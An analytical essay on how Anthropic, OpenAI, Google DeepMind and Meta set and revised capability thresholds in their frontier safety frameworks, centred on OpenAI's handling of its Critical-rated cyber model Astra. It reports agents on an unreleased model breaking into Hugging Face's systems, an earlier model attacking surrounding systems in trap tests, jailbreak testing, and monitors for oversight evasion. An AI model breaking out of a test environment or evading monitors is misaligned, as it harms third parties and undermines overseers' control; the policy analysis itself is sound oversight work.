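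According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that it was now acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for significantly helping "relevant threat actors" with chemical or biological weapons. The news item does not name the threshold, but "now" suggests the one for novel weapons, because Anthropic had used ASL-3 protections against the lesser danger since May 2025. If so, the two lists now concern existing models.

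The same report showed that safeguards on paper may not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not cover its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, so the risk was smaller than it would have been in a public product. The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic cited ASL-3 as a standard that had proved feasible.

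### Five versions of the AI research threshold

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 and has since reworded it four times.

| Version | What crosses the threshold | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development | Progress could outpace the company's ability to evaluate and address new risks |
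| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level (AI R&D-4): a model that fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Higher level (AI R&D-5): a model that dramatically accelerates effective scaling | The two abilities call for different safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | A working definition of dramatic acceleration |
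| 3.1, April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost; or progress at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI | Readers could mistake doubled progress for doubled productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly | A steady or slowing pace should not count |

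The lower of the 2025 thresholds, AI R&D-4, became a problem once models came near it. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The company had already promised to publish a sabotage report for each new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.6's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, so it was doing much of this work without conceding that the threshold had been reached.

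In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the threshold for automating a junior researcher and kept only the much higher threshold for research. It listed the risk of sabotage separately, triggered by how much access and autonomy AI systems have. Anthropic did not argue that an automated junior researcher would be harmless. The reason that best fits the change is its general complaint that thresholds were ambiguous, which is a problem of measurement.

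Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains the new measure in a footnote: "double the rate of progress" means two normal years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Effective scale then grows 9-fold in a normal year, and at double the rate it would grow 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If the normal yearly multiple is G, the threshold is G², not 2G. Doubling researchers' productivity is a lower bar, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

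In July, Anthropic added a requirement to its numerical test. Version 3.1 required progress to be twice the rate expected without AI, and version 3.4 also requires it to be twice the fastest earlier rate. Suppose progress would have slowed to 3-fold a year without AI's help, but AI tools keep it at the usual 9-fold. Since 3² is 9, progress is twice the rate expected without AI, which meets the version 3.1 test. Version 3.4 would require 81-fold progress. Anthropic also replaced the condition that continuing the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration" with one that this must seem likely.

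Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, and that a constant pace gives no strong reason to expect this. This reason is coherent and concerns harm, but Anthropic raised the threshold when it was close to reaching it. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and the August Risk Report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15. In that report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes.

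METR, which had access to an unredacted version, calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. The estimate was so close to the threshold that the choice of baseline could easily have determined whether the models were judged to have crossed it.

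### Commitments that depend on competitors

In version 3.0, Anthropic moved its firmest promises to delay into an appendix and made them depend on what competitors do. Two of these promises apply only to "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the automated AI research threshold.

- If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
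- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can.

The third promise, to try to match a rival's markedly better safeguard, involves no duty to delay.

These conditions don't cover the case that worried Anthropic most, in which several companies are close together and one of them has poor safeguards. Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe, so neither promise to delay applies. The promises also don't apply if Anthropic lacks "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, which may keep their models and safeguards secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information and have to use its best judgement.

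Anthropic put procedural limits on the competitor anchor. If it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk, and it justifies going ahead partly because rivals pose that risk anyway, it must publish how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the decision. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small. In version 3.1, it clarified that it could still pause in any other circumstances.

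### The thresholds Anthropic has crossed

Anthropic's first *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

In the second, its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the more cautious rating. It also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than its best public one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release the model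 but was not slowing development broadly.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had met the automated AI research threshold. Eight days earlier, it had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. Anthropic could therefore state on November 9 that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold.

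Others had already reached the same conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

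The announcement suggests that Anthropic did not tighten the definition in July only to avoid crossing the threshold, since it declared the threshold crossed four months later. It is less clear what the declaration requires. Anthropic's list for this threshold includes security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, better testing of safeguards, and externally reviewed Risk Reports, but no pause. The promises in the appendix apply only if a "highly capable" model exists or is imminent, and Anthropic did not name one when it declared the threshold met. It wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

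Three weeks later, on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's steps as voluntary actions towards principles for legislation. A harm anchor would require holding a model back until safeguards catch up, and Anthropic did this after giving up its unconditional promise to do so. But pausing general release does not by itself slow AI research inside the company, where the danger behind this threshold begins.

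## How did OpenAI's thresholds change, and what happened when a model reached the highest one?

OpenAI has replaced its framework only once, in April 2025, so there are fewer revisions to interpret than for Anthropic. But in August 2026 one of its models reached OpenAI's highest threshold while the rule for that threshold was still in force. The case shows how OpenAI applied a limit it had written before it knew what it would have to give up to comply.

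### From scores to "sufficiently minimize"

Under the 2023 beta, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with its safeguards on, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or lower. The scale was crude, but it set a fixed limit on the danger that could remain after safeguards.

In version 2, OpenAI removed the ceiling. It now assigns levels based only on a model's capability. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new route with "no ready precedent". OpenAI may release a model at either level once safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk.

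| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI rates | Risk before and after safeguards | Capability, and then each safeguard separately |
| Condition for release | A score of "medium" or lower after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for further development | A score of "high" or lower after safeguards | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
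| Critical in cybersecurity (first of two routes) | Working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects" | The same in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Critical in AI research | Fully autonomous research, such as finding a way to halve the computing power needed | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |
| Persuasion | Four risk levels | Outside the framework |

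OpenAI gave a reason for each half of this change. It called rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach". This criticism is fair, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on such tests even if an attacker with a good jailbreak could still get the answers. The company learns more by examining each safeguard. OpenAI also said it was dropping "low" and "medium" because those levels had played no operational part in its work. That reason fits "medium" poorly, because "medium" had been the ceiling for release. OpenAI could have improved its tests of safeguards and still kept a limit on the risk that remained after them.

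OpenAI also changed two of the Critical triggers. The cybersecurity trigger is now easier to reach because it no longer requires a model to be able to break into all software. The AI research trigger looks harder to reach. It used to require a model to find one large efficiency gain by itself, which a model could do long before it made the whole field move five times faster, as the new trigger requires. OpenAI didn't explain either rewording in its change log.

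### What the phrase commits OpenAI to

OpenAI mostly commits to following a procedure. For every plausible way a release could lead to severe harm, it has to identify safeguards, choose how to measure each one and set an "efficacy threshold" for it. Staff put the results and an assessment of the residual risk in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks", and can make it without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

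This is a real constraint, because somebody has to write down how the model could cause a disaster and what would stop it. But OpenAI does not say how unlikely the disaster must become. An appendix lists evidence that might persuade the group, such as the effort testers need to find a jailbreak or the time it takes to patch one, but OpenAI calls the list illustrative. One possible argument is that monitors will catch attackers within "an acceptable time frame" and before they do harm on "an unacceptable scale". OpenAI defines neither phrase. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed version 2's clearer structure but objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The efficacy thresholds could in principle supply that level, but OpenAI sets them for each release and has not promised to publish them.

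Whenever the group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it must also consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from rival models that have crossed the same threshold, given the safeguards on them.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

A separate clause goes further. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may change the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, the company said it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would then have to meet three conditions:

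- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

In the invented example from earlier, OpenAI's safeguards would cut the risk 200-fold and a rival's only 20-fold. The clause could let OpenAI relax its safeguards to a 25-fold cut, provided that total risk hardly rose. Misuse could meet that condition, because if every attacker OpenAI turns away simply uses the rival's model, strict safeguards prevent little harm and mainly inconvenience honest users.

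The argument doesn't apply to harm that a model causes on its own initiative, because a badly controlled model at OpenAI adds its own chance of an accident, however many exist elsewhere. Yet the clause covers every safeguard in the capability area, including those against misaligned models. Only the first condition could rule out such cases, and OpenAI would judge whether the increase was "meaningful".

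The required public announcement probably makes the clause unattractive to use. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it released Astra, the model that reached Critical, and instead based its case on its own safeguards. At least one competitor had also been careful, since Anthropic had released a safer version of its most cyber-capable model in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

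### Why persuasion disappeared

In the beta, a model was "high" for persuasion if it could match "a country-wide change agent", and "critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI described a "critical" model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

Version 2 has no threshold for persuasion. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not meet these criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a response from society does not excuse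 OpenAI from making its own.

OpenAI's argument works for the lower level, because a swayed election is serious but hard to express as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It works badly for the higher level, because anyone who controlled a state through a model could easily do damage on that scale. OpenAI could also have moved persuasion to its "Research Categories", along with nuclear weapons and self-replicating models, which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. Its stated reason for the change was the kind of harm involved, and it cited no new evidence that persuasive models are safer than it had thought. Under version 2, no level of persuasive ability would by itself oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a release.

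### The rule for Critical models

When a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The rules for biology and AI research are almost identical.

Read literally, the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if it has not built them. Another passage mostly makes up for this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not the company plans a release. Together, the passages mean that OpenAI must stop, decide what protection would be adequate, and continue only once that protection is in place.

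The beta had illustrated this with a hypothetical case. OpenAI's staff find a better way to prompt a model, and forecast that a model still in training will become "critical" for cybersecurity within six months. The company then stops developing that model until safeguards lower its score to "high". Outside auditors check the result, if OpenAI can find qualified ones.

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI described the safeguards and security controls for High models over several pages but left the Critical standard for later. It expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

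### Astra, from suspicion to release

The tightening began after an accident involving a different model. During a cybersecurity test, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could run code or reach the internet through tools. It then decided workload by workload what could safely resume.

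On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights.

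On August 18, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of Astra workloads were also on hold until the company could move them into more secure environments.

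Monitoring also added a running cost. OpenAI now required automated monitors to watch all uses of Astra with tools. If a monitor raises a highest-priority alert and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitors need roughly 20% as much computing power as running the model for the work they watch. The figure varies a lot between workloads and is a share of the monitored work, not of OpenAI's total computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company would not bill customers for the monitoring.

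OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI had rated at that level, and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. It extended monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as a "significant compute cost".

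Whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule depends on when Astra reached Critical. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that point. OpenAI paused only some of Astra's training and continued the rest under stricter controls. If the duty to halt began on August 7, OpenAI met it only in part. If it began on September 1, OpenAI had already chosen its safeguards, so the duty had lapsed before it could apply. The company deserves some credit for acting on a suspicion, because waiting for proof would have been cheaper. But there was no published Critical standard, so nobody outside the company could check whether it had met one on either date.

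### How strong was the evidence for the rating?

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. This was weak evidence, because its training data may have included some of the flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public only between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

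Experiments by OpenAI's own specialists bear more directly on the definition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that they gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised without contributing ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the protective sandbox of a widely used browser. The specialists then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

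The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security laboratory, tested Astra and found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra broke into browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have used that last finding to justify a lower rating, because one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems. Under the beta's wording, "all software projects", the model could not have reached Critical by the first route. OpenAI applied the stricter rating anyway, to its own considerable disadvantage, which is the best evidence in the case that it treated the threshold as a judgement about danger.

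### How strong was the evidence for the safeguards?

OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra taking harmful action that nobody had asked for. Its headline figure for the first danger was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%.

The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement over earlier GPT models. The figures appear to come from OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests, in which attacker models had written the prompts to defeat those earlier models. OpenAI says it therefore expects the earlier models to score lower. It tried to make the test a fairer measure of how Astra would handle later attacks by taking half the prompts from an attacker whose work it had kept out of Astra's training.

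A refusal rate is also only an indirect measure of risk. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts at a request that the model refuses 91.5% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. At a refusal rate of 59%, the chance is over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, OpenAI has further layers that block harmful answers, and one harmful answer does not amount to a cyberattack. These factors should reduce the risk, perhaps greatly, but the published figures are not enough to calculate by how much.

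OpenAI also tested the other layers. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria and found none. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that could be used to get help with developing attacks, and the company added protections against them. Part of the testing for that search took about 200,000 GPU-hours. To test for the second danger, OpenAI set up traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable everywhere.

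Restricting access may matter more than any of these results. OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned a wider programme, Daybreak Blue, for vetted defenders. In one evaluation, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a demonstration attack, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. Keeping most of the dangerous ability from attackers therefore depends on OpenAI vetting people correctly and on those people keeping their accounts secure.

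### Did OpenAI say how much risk was tolerable?

OpenAI named three catastrophes to plan against: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a break-in to the international financial system costing billions. It did not publish the probability it would accept for any of them, or an estimate of the probability that remained after safeguards. It said that an internal Safeguards Report had informed the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. The framework requires such a report to assess residual risk, so the company may have a figure or a ranking that it has not disclosed. It has a good reason to withhold details that would help attackers, but publishing a limit on total risk would help them little.

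The history therefore supports two accounts of the threshold's effect. According to the first, OpenAI slowed down because of a rule written before anyone knew how burdensome it would be. The company held back its largest training run, accepted high monitoring costs and kept its best cyber capability from most paying customers. Fortune reported that it was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. A company using only convenient protections would have had no reason to take these steps.

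OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra when it explained the delays, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold contributed. In September it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident, although in August it had told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it. The threshold may have had little to do with the pause, but it was clearly the reason for the strictest security rules and for monitoring every use of Astra with tools, because OpenAI tied those measures to the possible Critical rating.

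According to the second account, OpenAI decided that the risk was low enough when it had finished the safeguards it could build in about a month. Much of the published evidence fits this account because it measures improvement over the last model, Sol: fewer successful jailbreaks, fewer attempts on forbidden targets, and about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Such improvement is the relevant test under a feasibility anchor. Under a harm anchor, the remaining risk must be below R\*, and a large improvement can still fall short if the new model is much more dangerous to begin with.

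This account also has a weakness, because the best safeguards available may have been good enough, in which case both anchors lead to the same decision. The older rules might not have blocked the release either. The standard version of Astra, which refuses nearly all requests to create attacks, could plausibly have scored "medium" under the beta. The Daybreak Blue version could not have scored "medium" on its abilities alone, but OpenAI had said in 2023 that restricting a model to trusted parties might count as an effective safeguard.

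OpenAI's restriction on cyber capabilities comes closest to showing whether its decisions followed tolerable harm or achievable safeguards. OpenAI could not make those capabilities safe for everyone, so it withheld them from most people. A company that followed feasibility alone would have released them with the best filters it had. On balance, the level of danger determined when OpenAI took extra precautions and which capabilities it withheld. For the rest, OpenAI judged for itself whether the safeguards it had were enough, and nothing it published would have required it to keep waiting if they had been somewhat worse.

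### The rewrite that has not appeared

On August 18, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, which mostly dates back to 2023, because models were now approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made the preparedness team responsible for running the tests and reporting on them every month, but it is not certain who does this work now. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

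OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, gave the clearest sign of where the rewrite might lead. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration and offered only initial guidelines, adding that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". The proposal would move the main decision from releasing a model to training it, which makes sense after an accident that happened during testing. It would also make the missing limit harder to overlook, since developers can't argue that a risk is acceptable without specifying what is acceptable.

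OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 18 overview of its safeguards, covers the same stages from research to release but does not announce one. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is a separate document about legal compliance, in which OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The April 2025 rules therefore still apply to the next model that reaches Critical. They require OpenAI to halt until it has specified a standard, which it has not yet published.

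## How did Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers set theirs?

Google DeepMind and Meta describe their thresholds in terms of harm more directly than OpenAI does, but neither quantifies the harm. Google DeepMind arrived at this wording over several revisions, while Meta started with it. xAI and the coding company Magic instead set limits as test scores.

### Google's route to "expected harm"

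Google DeepMind still sets its Critical Capability Levels as it did in 2024, by identifying the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. It now describes the resulting levels differently.

Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) gave numbers for two of the levels. A model reached the higher cyber level if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more", compared with the AI tools of 2024. It reached the first level for AI research if it made AI progress much faster, for example twice as fast as between 2020 and 2024. Google said it had set its levels conservatively and that it was unclear how far they would translate into real harm.

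Google removed both numbers in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). A model now reaches the cyber level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", and the weapons level uses the same phrase. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI, so a rival's dangerous model doesn't lower the harm attributed to Google's.

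Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so the phrase brings in likelihood, which capability thresholds usually leave out. But "severe scale" could describe either the attack or the expected harm, and Google doesn't specify which or give a figure for "severe". Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, which adds 10 expected deaths a year. If "severe scale" describes the attack, the model has crossed the level, and a model that raised the chance by a hundredth as much would have too. If it describes the expected harm, 10 deaths a year are presumably far too few. The new wording is closer to a harm anchor than the old one, but outsiders will find it harder to check.

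Version 3.0 also narrowed the AI research level. Version 2.0 covered any model that could speed up AI development this much, but version 3.0 covers only a model that already has. Read literally, the new wording means Google would recognise the danger only after the acceleration had begun. Its "alert thresholds", which it sets slightly below each critical level, should give some warning.

### Tracked levels below the critical ones

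Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe. The weapons level covers models that give people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of an attack on that smaller scale.

When a model reaches the tracked level, Google must develop and test safeguards and assess the remaining risk, and an internal governance body must accept that risk before a general release. At a critical level, Google must also write a safety case. The tracked level therefore starts much the same process earlier but requires less proof.

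The other tracked level is for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that they would seriously undermine human control. Since version 2.0, Google had used almost the same words for a *critical* level. That earlier level was exploratory and had no acceptance test, so the change is not clearly a demotion. Google must now periodically assess the risk from such models, including when only its own staff use them.

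Google did drop the level above it, for models that could undermine control even while monitors read their reasoning. The only safeguard it had listed for that level was "future work". In version 2.0, it had already dropped its 2024 requirement to block all access to the most dangerous capabilities, which it had called an open research problem. Google explained the version 2.0 change by saying that one review process could cover every level. That may be right, but both changes removed a threshold or standard that nobody knew how to meet.

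### Security, and what other developers do

For misuse risks, Google recommended RAND's SL2 in versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 3.1 it recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states, roughly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. These measures include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response. Google strengthened its protection against insiders eleven months after Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its own standard.

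Google's reasons for each level hardly changed. For weapons, it still argues that the people a model would help most are unlikely to be highly skilled thieves. This overlooks skilled thieves who might sell or publish the weights. For cyberattacks, Google concedes that well-resourced states might want the model, but does not recommend security strong enough to stop them. It expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, so it thinks the "costs to innovation" of higher security are probably not warranted. Google is weighing costs against benefits here, but it gives no figures for either.

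Google recommends SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, despite the "substantial innovation costs", and says the whole field must adopt this level. More generally, it writes that some measures will effectively protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". In version 2.0, Google also warned that its own adoption of the framework "may depend on" whether others adopted similar protocols, but it removed that warning in version 3.0.

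Google's argument is partly right. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance that thieves get at least one set is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If one company makes its own weights impossible to steal, the chance falls to 10%, so acting alone removes almost half the risk. Acting alone achieves nothing if the other company's weights are certain to be stolen. It achieves the most when a company's model is well ahead of its rivals', because thieves cannot get an equivalent elsewhere.

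### When Google accepts a risk

If a model has reached no threshold, Google treats its risk as acceptable. If it has reached one for misuse, Google applies two tests:

- Safeguards must bring the residual risk of a release "to an acceptable level". Google considers how well they work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted such misuse, and what other public models can do. If those models are similarly capable and poorly protected, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.
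- Security must reach the recommended level or be adequate for another reason, such as matching what other developers apply to similar models. Google can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

The first test is circular because Google never defines an acceptable level of risk. It says only that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Both tests let Google take rivals' models into account, but for AI research Google excludes those models from the first test. This is a sensible exception that OpenAI's clause about rivals lacks.

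Version 3.1 is stricter than 3.0 in two respects. Google now presents the two tests as the conditions for accepting a risk, rather than as examples of what might make it acceptable. It also changed its example of how to check safeguards. In 3.0, the example was whether they made the risk "substantially lower" than an unprotected model's, which measures improvement. In 3.1, it is whether attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards at all.

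Google has become less explicit about pausing deployment or further development. In version 2.0, it wrote that it might do so if readily available safeguards were not sufficient. Both later versions omit that sentence. Google must still judge the residual risk acceptable before releasing a model that has reached a threshold. But it needs to pass only the security test to continue developing a model that is dangerous only through misuse.

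### Meta starts from the catastrophe

Meta lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and works out "threat scenarios" that could produce them. It then identifies the abilities each scenario requires and tests how much a model would contribute. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls thresholds set this way outcome-based. Meta prefers them because the outcomes worth preventing change less than models' abilities do. Its approach differs less from other frameworks than the name suggests, since other developers also work backwards from disasters and Meta also tests abilities.

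Meta (2025) published its first framework in February of that year. It replaced this in April 2026 with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main standard | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | The model could "substantially contribute to" one |
| At Critical, the highest level | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| At High | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
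| An outcome counts as new if | Existing tools cannot achieve it | Existing tools cannot achieve it without general-purpose AI |
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, and loss of control |

Meta's main standard for rating a model Critical is now easier to meet. A model can reach Critical if continuing to develop it could, on its own, substantially contribute to a scenario, which Meta defines as being a "material factor" in the outcome. A model that "uniquely enables" a scenario must be an "essential controlling factor". This stricter standard remains a second way to reach Critical, for risks that Meta cannot mitigate in the planned release.

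Meta's 2025 and 2026 policies both rule out further work on a Critical model without adequate protection, so their obligations are closer than the headings and the new instruction suggest. In 2025 Meta promised to pause, try to reduce the risk to moderate, and investigate whether other barriers still stood in the way of a catastrophe. If none did, it would not develop the model further until it had found adequate safeguards. In 2026 it promises to continue development only after it has implemented safeguards and validated that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

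However, the 2026 text can also be read more loosely. Meta's summary table permits development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta does not define "acceptable" there. At Critical, where theft would do the most damage, Meta also still limits its protection against theft to what is feasible and commercially practicable, though it attaches no such condition at High.

Under Meta's 2025 rule, once a rival's model made some catastrophe possible, Meta could have argued that the outcome was no longer new and dropped it from the framework. The 2026 rule prevents this by changing what counts as new. But the comparison group in Meta's uplift experiments may use "existing AI models", so a rival's dangerous model could still make the uplift from Meta's model look small.

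### Meta's numbers

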